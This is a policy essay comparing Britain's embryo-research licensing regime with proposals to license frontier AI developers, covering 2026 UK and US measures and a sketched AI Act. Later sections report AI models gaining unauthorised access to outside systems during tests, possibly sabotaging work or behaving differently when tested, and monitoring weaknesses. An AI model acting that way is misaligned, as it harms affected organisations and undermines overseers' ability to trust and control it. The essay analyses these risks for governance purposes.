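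The objection to licensing with the best evidence is that the limits loosen step by step, but this also happens to bans. Parliament loosened the British rules three times in 35 years, in 2001, 2008 and 2015. Germany loosened its law in 2002, 2008 and 2011, and Australia did so twice in 24 years. By this crude count, each country loosened its law about once every twelve years, whether it started with a ban or with licences.

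Germany loosened its rules less than Britain and Australia did. It allowed imported cells and tests that help a couple have a child, but it still forbids destroying embryos for research. Britain and Australia allowed scientists to make new kinds of embryo, and then allowed the birth of children with altered inheritance. Someone who wants to protect embryos would therefore prefer the German record. Someone who mainly wants to prevent edited or cloned babies would find that both approaches have worked equally well.

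France's temporary exceptions to its ban led to permanent authorisation within nine years. Once laboratories had hired staff and started projects, ending the exceptions would have eliminated jobs and destroyed work in progress. Legislators who want a ban to last should probably be wary of temporary exceptions, unless they are willing to close working laboratories when the exceptions expire.

Finally, approval can become routine, and the Authority's unbroken run of 32 mitochondrial approvals suggests this may have happened. But routine approval has not weakened the 14-day limit or the ban on edited babies, because no committee can approve exceptions to either. When an Act sets the outer limits, lax licensing affects only what happens within them. The danger would be much greater if the regulator also set the limits.

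### The attempts to merge or abolish the Authority

A licensing system also depends on an institution, which ministers can close. In 2004 the government announced that it would replace the Authority and the Human Tissue Authority, which oversees the use of organs and other human tissue, with a single regulator. The first clause of the Department of Health's *Human Tissue and Embryos (Draft) Bill* (2007) would have dissolved both bodies and transferred their work to a Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos, which would also have overseen the safety of donated blood. Ministers presented the merger as part of a wider plan to reduce the number of health agencies, and in the same document praised the 1990 Act as a model for other countries.

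A committee of both Houses examined the draft that summer and advised against the merger, after hearing many warnings that a general body would lose expertise in embryology. The government dropped the merger in October 2007 and kept the rest of the bill, which became the 2008 Act.

The coalition government that took office in 2010 went further, announcing that July that it would abolish the Authority before the next election and divide its work between the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, and a new research regulator. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers transfer the Authority's functions without another full Act. They consulted on the plan in 2012, most respondents opposed it, and ministers abandoned it in January 2013. They asked Justin McCracken, a former head of the Health Protection Agency, to review the Authority and the Human Tissue Authority together, and both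 survived. Another review followed in 2017.

The government's 2023 review considered the question again and recommended that the Authority remain a separate public body. Its lead reviewer, Roland Green, found that a merger would save little money and could damage public confidence in the oversight of embryos. He accepted that other health regulators also inspect and license, but thought their fields were each too specialised for a merger to be worthwhile. Under DHSC's framework agreement of July 2026, the present arrangements between the department and the Authority run to 2029.

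The review is only partly independent evidence that the Authority works well. The department appointed Green, and his team gathered outside views mainly from 18 patient groups, doctors, nurses and clinics, at a meeting and in interviews. The team held no public consultation because the Authority was already running one on the law. People who deal with a regulator often prefer it to an unknown replacement. Their support could mean that licensing creates defenders, or that the regulator has become comfortable for those it regulates, and the review does little to show which.

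The outer limits also depend less on the Authority's survival than they may seem to. The 2007 draft kept the 14-day limit and a licensing system, and changed only who would run that system. If ministers had succeeded in abolishing the Authority in 2007 or 2010, keeping an embryo for 15 days would still have been a crime, but Britain might have lost the specialist inspectors who would notice.

### What a handful of countries cannot prove

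A country's history and public opinion can affect both which law it chooses and how long that law lasts. Germany probably chose a ban, and has kept it, because Germans remembered what doctors had done under the Nazis and their constitution begins with human dignity. If Powell's bill had become law in Britain in 1985, it might have fallen within ten years, as France's strict ban did, because British opinion was already moving away from a ban.

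The cases are also not independent. France adopted a limit that British and American committees had proposed, Australia studied Newcastle before it legislated, and China and Japan wrote criminal laws after the same scandal. German and Italian researchers rely on cell lines made under other countries' looser rules. The table's ten rows therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent cases would, and I could reasonably sort them differently.

 

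France's ban lasted 19 years if we count to its repeal in 2013, but only ten if we count to the first exceptions.

Hidden breaches could also change this comparison. He Jiankui announced his experiment himself, but a scientist who kept an embryo to day 16 and published nothing would not appear in it. Germany and Italy have no embryo research inspectors who might find out.

Britain is a poor example of licensing on its own, because its most durable rules, the 14-day limit and the bans on cloned and edited babies, are absolute prohibitions. Parliament has repeatedly widened what can be licensed, while the prohibitions have mostly stood. The British record therefore suggests that a few narrow bans can last when the law allows a good deal of other work, but it does not show that licences last longer than bans.

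Testing whether licensing helps the bans last would require a country with a 14-day limit and no regulator. The United States comes closest. No federal law stopped the Rockefeller team in 2016, but it ended its experiment by day 14, in line with the scientists' own guidelines. The Nuffield Council found no experiment that ran longer, which could mean that scientists everywhere respect the limit or that the embryos are too hard to keep alive. Until somebody can reliably grow them for longer, nobody can tell how much Britain's licensing system has helped the limit last.

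## What licensing of frontier AI developers exists or has been proposed?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, they need no licence to train, use or release a model in Britain or the United States. In June, however, the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. In Britain, several politicians have named the Warnock Committee as the example to follow.

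### The Warnock parallel

Verity Harding advised Nick Clegg when he was Deputy Prime Minister and then worked in AI. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) uses the space race, IVF and the internet as examples of people agreeing how to handle a new technology. The IVF chapter covers the history of the Warnock Committee and the Authority.

Williams, in *Book Review*, written for Exeter Cathedral, agrees with Harding that people and governments should set the boundaries for AI but finds the examples unconvincing. Williams objects that Britain made its embryo rules for one country, while AI is a global industry, and that Britain was slow. The objection about speed is hard to answer, because nine years passed between the committee's appointment and the Authority starting work.

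Baroness Harding (2026), a Conservative peer, drew the parallel in Parliament in *AI Systems*, a Lords debate on 8 January. She described the Warnock report as a British model for governing a global technology that had offered great opportunity and caused great fear. She praised the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, but said it only asks what the models do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work out what the models ought to do, and the law to follow from that.

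She overstated the committee's success a little when she said it had settled public opinion, since MPs backed Powell's ban seven months after it reported. She was right that the 14-day limit was set long before anyone could culture an embryo for that long, but a commission on advanced AI could hardly count on the same 32 years' notice.

Lord Leong (2026), replying for the government in *AI Systems*, did not take up the idea. He said that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and that regulators should deal with most AI where it is used, for example by a hospital, bank or employer. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave developers of general-purpose AI a free pass. Leong answered that the government was still working out which level to regulate, and that he personally doubted one bill could cover everything.

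Baroness Harding tried again on 26 January, asking for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, the minister again pointed to AISI's research. Three days later, in a debate on superintelligence, Lord Hunt, who as a minister had presented the 2001 ban on cloned babies, took up her proposal. He said that Warnock had "thought through the moral question before, not after, the technology was available", and that her framework had given Britain a competitive advantage.

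Hunt used the parallel to argue for a moratorium and an international agreement. Lord Tarassenko supported a commission but thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Clement-Jones recalled that eight years earlier a Lords committee on AI had recommended Warnock's approach, without result (Westminster Brief).

Most of these speakers wanted to copy the committee and said little about the licensing body it led to. Clement-Jones came closest to discussing such a body when he listed licences for advanced AI among the proposals of ControlAI, a campaign group that had helped Hunt with the debate.

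### Proposals for a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early statement of the case for regulating frontier models. It argues that these models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in public use, and the abilities spread quickly to other people. It calls for official safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards, such as licensing or a supervisor with powers to punish. Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so people at companies that would need the licences helped to shape the idea.

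Two months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress has not enacted it.

Later designs borrowed from drug regulation, in which a company must prove to an official body that its product is safe before selling it. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes this "approval regulation" for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before release. *Certified Safe* lists several difficulties with this approach, including unreliable tests and companies that release a model without permission. A regulator would also need a further rule for the months between training and release, when the company's own staff could use the finished model.

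Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, were more doubtful. Carpenter is a historian of the US Food and Drug Administration, and they argue that simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly. A drug is a definite product, but it is hard to say where one AI model ends and the next begins. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the worst harms are, and many firms may share responsibility for one system.

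The fullest British plan is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would turn AISI into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Applicants would submit plans for reducing risks and for shutting the system down.
- A compute licence, for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
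- An application licence, for firms that build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

Like the 1990 Act, the plan adds outright bans. Nobody could build a system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, that escapes its assigned environment, or that improves other AI systems. A board would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut a model down.

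The plan's compute licence would apply to many data centres that could not train a frontier model in any useful time. About a hundred of the Nvidia H100 chips that AI companies were buying in 2023 would be enough to cross the compute threshold, but a data centre that just meets it would need to run non-stop for more than three years to carry out 10^25 operations. The plan's ban on AI that improves AI is also very broad, because developers routinely use existing models to write code and prepare training data for new ones.

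Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, proposes a lighter approach in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, with compulsory testing before release and a regulator that enforces the safety promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Ritchie compares this with the rules on cars, which cover both how people drive and whether cars have seatbelts. A regulator could ask a handful of developers to make their models hard to misuse, instead of asking thousands of firms that buy the models, as happens now.

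The two plans differ most on AISI. ControlAI would give it the power to license, while Ritchie would keep it separate from the regulator and restrict what passes between them, so that developers keep sharing their concerns with AISI's scientists. Ritchie seems right about the risk, because AISI has no legal power to see a model, and a developer that feared a refusal or a fine would have good reason to show it less. But if a law compelled access, as Tarassenko suggested the government consider, AISI would depend less on developers' goodwill.

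### Objections

In the United States, the first obstacle to licensing is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish encryption code, which the government treated as an export that needed a licence. An appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did, so the ruling never became binding.

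A company that wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, could argue, as Bernstein did, that a licence requirement restricts its speech. The argument is much weaker against a training licence, because running a data centre is not obviously speech. It is also weaker against a licence to sell access to a model whose weights stay private.

American agencies also need power from Congress. In *West Virginia v EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Licensing the AI industry would probably be such a decision, so a president who wanted a lasting system would need an Act of Congress.

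Another objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, argues that licensing models would concentrate power in a few firms and that governments should instead regulate how people use AI. A Lords committee later warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

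A high threshold partly answers this objection, because a start-up that never trains a frontier model would never need a training licence. It is less help to a firm trying to catch up, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete. ControlAI's compute licence would apply even to fairly small data centres.

Critics also doubt that regulators know enough. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says many British regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise in AI. In Hunt's debate, one peer doubted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could manage its existing duties, let alone regulate superintelligence. Britain does have an unusual source of expertise in AISI, which employs more than 100 technical specialists.

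Expertise would not settle what the test should be, however. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Authority's committees can ask whether a project needs embryos, but there is not yet an agreed question as plain as that for an AI model.

### What the American government can do

The table compares the main measures in both countries. None requires a licence.

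| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | A top model approaching release | The developer, by agreeing to give access | Up to 30 days before release |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Foreign access to a model | The Commerce Department | Release |
| California's SB 53, in force | Training above 10^26 FLOP; the main duties start at $500 million in revenue | The developer; the state can fine it for breaking the disclosure rules | Release, with reports on risks from internal use |
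| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over $500 million in revenue | As in California | Safety plans and incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The developer, with outside auditors from 2028 | Safety practices, checked every year |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, not passed | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | Congress, through a ban | Development |
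| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not passed by the end of November | Reliance on a model by an essential service, on one reading | Ministers | Models in use |

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American firms may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and calls the result licensing in practice.

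The label partly fits, because a developer who has seen this happen will probably ask officials before releasing its next model. But an applicant for a licence can normally read the test it has to pass. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell why a model was unacceptable in June and acceptable in July.

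Export controls also apply only when an American firm supplies something to a foreign country or person. They give officials no general authority over training, or over what a company's American staff do with a model it keeps in-house.

The states have passed disclosure laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the two largest. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York will allow 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using models internally, which the federal measures do not require.

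Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can report that a company has broken its own safety plan. In all three states, though, the company writes the plan and decides whether to release the model, without needing an official's approval.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go further than licensing. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban on systems with precursor traits would cover some already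 in use.

If that is right, the bill would limit work already under way, a problem Parliament avoided with the 14-day limit because nobody was yet working at that point. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would at least name an activity, but companies already use AI in so much of their research that drafters would struggle to define where the forbidden part starts.

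### Where British legislation stands

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but ministers have not published a bill to do it. Existing regulators still police AI at the point of use. The government has taken powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as a minister told MPs (Westminster Brief), but these do not cover the training of the models behind the chatbots.

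Two parliamentary committees asked for more in the autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) first. The committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) then found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. For example, ministers cannot insist on seeing a model or halt its deployment, and controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models are insufficient. The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access.

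The cooperation is working for now. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Narayan (2026) reported that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed weeks of talks with the companies and the American government to keep AISI's access to models before release. The need for weeks of talks suggests that Britain could easily lose that access.

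Narayan also said the government might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as health, energy and water, to deal with AI that escapes control. A week later ministers tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow.

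In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads what seems to be the same amendment much more broadly. On this reading, if a power company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Even so, this supervision would begin after the model came into use, and the developer would not need permission to train or release it.

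Smith fears that such powers would delay Britain's access to new models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, compared with the United States. These figures give the argument only modest support, because Britain had no law on frontier AI and other causes must explain much of the delay there.

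On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt common guardrails in 2027, during Britain's presidency, including independent expert checks on how developers manage risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promises to pass the cyber bill but does not mention a licence. Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek that agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law.

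Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was blunter on 6 December, when he told the BBC that testing before release should not become a legal duty. He said no single country could pass such a law and Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

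The risk is real, because American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models and could leave a market of Britain's size. But Britain could also lose access to models without regulating them. Ritchie points out that the American government cut foreigners off from Fable, one of Anthropic's models, after its release, and Britain had no say. Ritchie accepts that a British ban could not keep out a pandemic that someone started with a foreign model, but argues that it could keep out a chatbot that is easily drawn into sexual conversations with children.

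Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Such a law could regulate the release of models to British customers, but it would have little effect on a model that a company trains and uses in California.

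## Which parts of the embryo regime would carry over to AI?

A British law on frontier AI could borrow most of its structure from the 1990 Act, even if it covered only models that companies train or sell in Britain. The 14-day limit, which admirers of the Warnock Committee cite more than any other part of the system, is much harder to copy because nobody has found a numerical limit for AI models that stays meaningful as methods improve.

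| Feature of the embryo regime | Would it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ban and a licence in the same Act | Yes | It works if Parliament can name the forbidden act |
| Permission for the research itself | With changes | Models can do harm before release, but companies keep using them after the research ends |
| A limit anyone can check by counting | No | Better methods change what a given amount of computing can produce |
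| A limit set before it binds | Mostly no | Companies already do much of the work that a limit would cover |
| A lay majority | With changes | Lay members can judge acceptable risk but need far more technical help |
| Approval project by project | With changes | Large training runs are few, but a model keeps changing |
| Wider permissions only by a vote in Parliament | Yes | The vote would bind only what happens in Britain |

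### Bans, licences and votes

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an essay against building human-level general AI, divides AI much as the 1990 Act divides embryo research. It proposes that governments prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, using definitions "as crisp as possible", and leave other powerful systems to strong institutions that can handle grey areas. This combination suits a divided public because it offers firm bans to people who fear the worst and gives developers a lawful way to work. But the British bans cover acts that a court can recognise, such as placing a human embryo in an animal. A ban on superintelligence would depend on a level of ability, and experts could disagree about whether a system had reached it.

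Embryo researchers need permission before they start because the law protects the embryo in the dish. For AI, the reason to require permission would be that a model can do harm inside the company that makes it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, argued in January 2025 that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage their risks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. A licence needed only for release would not have covered these tests.

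Work on an embryo also ends by day 14, but a company may use a model for months after training it and then sell it to millions of people. An AI law would therefore need separate permissions for training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it.

Parliament's control over loosening the rules would be easier to copy. Ministers could lower a threshold or forbid a new practice by regulations, but relaxing an outright ban would take a new Act, so companies would have to argue for looser limits in public. However, a badly drawn AI rule could be as hard to change as the 14-day limit.

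The 1990 Act also makes the applicant prove its case. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress seems to have put more of the burden on the government. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, complains that the bill would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the bill better.

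### Lay members and single projects

Whether a project justifies using human embryos is partly a moral question, which a bishop can weigh as well as a geneticist. Whether an AI model could help somebody build a weapon is a technical question, but how much danger the public should accept is not, and the people exposed to that danger have a good claim to decide it. Lorica (2026), who is wary of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria for calling a model safe enough to help build its successor.

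When the Crick Institute applied for a licence, outside scientists reviewed the research design and a committee with lay members made the decision. An AI regulator could divide the work in the same way, but it would need a much larger technical staff, and it should probably bar anyone who owns shares in the companies or recently worked for them from serving as chair.

The difficulty in approving AI projects one at a time is deciding what counts as a project. The number of applicants looks manageable, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, the firm and the likely harms, and can see that development and testing are taking place. A drug company registers a molecule before trials begin, and the regulator follows the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. An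 embryo licence is just as specific about what it covers.

The developer of an AI model can train it further, connect it to new tools or run thousands of copies together. A regulator would have to license the original training run and then decide which later changes were large enough to need new approval.

Two of Carpenter and Ezell's points favour licensing AI. Approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms, and few firms develop frontier AI. A firm that expects to need approval for its next product also has a strong reason to behave well with its current one, and AI companies release new models often.

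### Counting days and counting operations

Warnock wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a duty to report any model above 10^25 operations and a hard limit of 10^27, with a second limit on how fast a finished system may run. It argues that security features in the chips could meter their use and stop the chips when permission ran out. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

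The law would have to define how to count operations, just as section 3(4) of the 1990 Act defines when the 14 days begin. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether to include the computing used to generate training data or to improve the model after training. They could probably settle this, but what the number represents is a greater problem.

An embryo on its tenth day is about as developed in 2026 as it would have been in 1990. Better culture methods help more embryos reach day 14, but they do not make embryos develop faster. Better training methods, by contrast, let a developer get more ability out of each operation. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year and a model takes *C* operations to train today, an equally able model will take *C*/*g*^*t* operations in *t* years.

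Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months since 2012, which makes *g* nearly three. Progress may now be faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If training methods have sped up in proportion, the yearly factor is nine, but that assumption is rough because some of the gain may come from larger computers. Epoch AI's newer figure, a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, is for the price of using models, so it does not translate directly into training compute.

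The table applies both rates to ControlAI's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. The times are for a data centre of 100 H100 chips, which just meets ControlAI's separate threshold for a compute licence.

| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold yearly gain | Time on 100 chips | Operations needed, ninefold yearly gain | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3.2 years | 10^25 | 3.2 years |
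| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13 months | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4 months | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6 weeks | 1.4 × 10^22 | 38 hours |

Even at the slower rate, within three years a small firm could spend about six weeks training an unlicensed model as capable as those the threshold was meant to catch. Ministers could keep pace by cutting the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, but they would then have to license more and more small firms and university groups, many of them doing nothing dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that its limits might have to fall, or that the amount of computing might become largely irrelevant.

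Compute would still help a regulator decide whom to inspect, since the largest runs will probably keep producing the most capable models. But a compute limit on what anyone may build would weaken every year. Australia's regulator has already had to stop counting days for embryo models and judge their stage of development instead. An AI regulator would likewise have to judge what a model can do, which is much harder than counting days or compute.

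The 14-day limit also came long before it stopped any experiment. A limit on AI that builds better AI would come late, since by Calvin's account Claude already leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. No company is known to have handed the whole cycle to AI, so Parliament could still forbid that before anybody had much to lose. But it may not have long, because according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the research from speeding up further.

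### Money, expertise, copies and danger

Embryo research brings in little money, whereas Anthropic, according to Calvin, has agreed to $500 billion of computing deals. A company with such bills would find it hard to wait while its rivals go ahead. Calvin criticizes Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, arguing that a company can raise the industry's standards only if it stays at the frontier.

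Amodei's argument is as much a reason for licensing as an objection to it, because under a rule that binds every company, no company has to stop alone. Drug companies also make large profits under a system of official approval. The reply is weaker when the competitors are countries. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds argues against a British law on the grounds that frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China. *Keep the Future Human* says that developers can usually escape a local ban by moving, so it proposes that the two countries agree on limits. It argues that the limits would be easy to check because a few firms control the supply of advanced chips. Britain could join such an agreement but could not create one alone.

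The companies also know more about their models than any regulator does, whereas the Authority can ask university scientists to review an embryo project. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop safely, and adding detailed rules as officials learn. This approach assumes that a regulator can judge a company's safety practices before it knows enough to write detailed rules. The 1990 Act partly works this way, combining exact bans with a looser test for licences.

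Outside experts can also close some of the gap if companies give them access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. That month METR also reported that two outsiders, one of them a METR employee, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new weaknesses. Money need not be an obstacle, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, several times the Authority's yearly income. But these companies gave access voluntarily, and only a law could stop them from withdrawing it.

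Copying is harder to deal with. When the Authority suspends a licence, the embryos are still in the laboratory's freezer. Once a company publishes a model's weights, neither it nor a regulator can get them back. Transferring an embryo to a woman is also irreversible, and Parliament put its strictest rules on that step. An AI law could do the same for publishing weights, though this would not help if somebody stole them first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts weak safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in British law.

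The fourth and most serious difference is how much harm a single breach could do. If a scientist secretly kept an embryo until day 16, the breach would matter morally, but it would hurt no member of the public, and the limit would still bind everyone else. A single dangerous AI system might harm people everywhere. The Authority can manage with an inspection every two years because it can tolerate an occasional failure, but an AI regulator might not be able to.

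On the other hand, people have more common ground on AI catastrophe than they ever had on the embryo, because nobody defends a catastrophe. They disagree mostly about how likely one is and what would prevent it. Evidence can narrow that disagreement, but it has not yet done so enough for Parliament to pass a law.

### A three-layer AI Act

Suppose that Parliament passed an AI Act modelled on the 1990 Act, with these rules:

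| Layer | What it would cover | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibitions | Letting a system start training its own successor without a person's approval; running a model after the regulator has ordered it stopped | Ministers could add bans by regulations; only a new Act could remove one |
| Licensable activities | Training a model with more than 10^25 operations; using it inside the company; releasing it | The regulator would grant licences; ministers could lower the threshold by regulations |
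| Outside the Act | Smaller models, and ordinary products built on licensed ones | Ministers could bring them in by regulations |

Each licence would name a person responsible, as embryo licences do. The regulator would have to be satisfied that the company could detect and stop dangerous behaviour.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the threshold, would take about two months on 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. A decision at the Authority's usual pace would take longer, but the developer could apply while preparing the data and chips.

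The regulator could not know in advance what the model would be able to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis the chance that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. A sensible regulator would therefore approve the run in steps, as the Crick's gene-editing team planned its work. It might require a pause for tests each time the total compute tripled, at 3 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26 operations. Compute works well here because the regulator can use it to schedule tests without relying on it to measure the danger.

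**Internal deployment.** The company now wants its staff and AI agents to use the finished model before anyone outside can. This stage matters because in July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Anthropic reviews models before such use, but Calvin points out that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding rules on internal deployment.

Before granting the licence, the regulator would want evidence that the model would not secretly sabotage the company's work, or that monitoring would catch it if it did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered almost exactly this question for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards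 and training. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The outcome would therefore depend on the wording of the Act. A regulator that had to find the risk probably low could grant the licence, but on the same facts, one that had to be satisfied by the company's evidence should refuse it. The argument that a model is too limited to be dangerous also stops holding as models improve, so the company could not safely reuse it in its next application.

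The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. A regulator with legal powers could demand more evidence, but some of what it needed would still not exist, for three reasons.

Tests can stop being informative. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so for its February 2026 report it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. A regulator could hardly use that kind of evidence to license a new model, which would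 have no public record yet.

Unlike an embryo, a model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this doubt about Anthropic's alignment tests in March, and Anthropic conceded in its August report that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even with an honest test. If a company ran 10,000 trial tasks and saw no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a model that did a million tasks inside the company would sabotage about 300 of them. Reading the records afterwards can also miss failures. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The incident happened in January, and the company found it in August. It then searched 481 million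 transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage.

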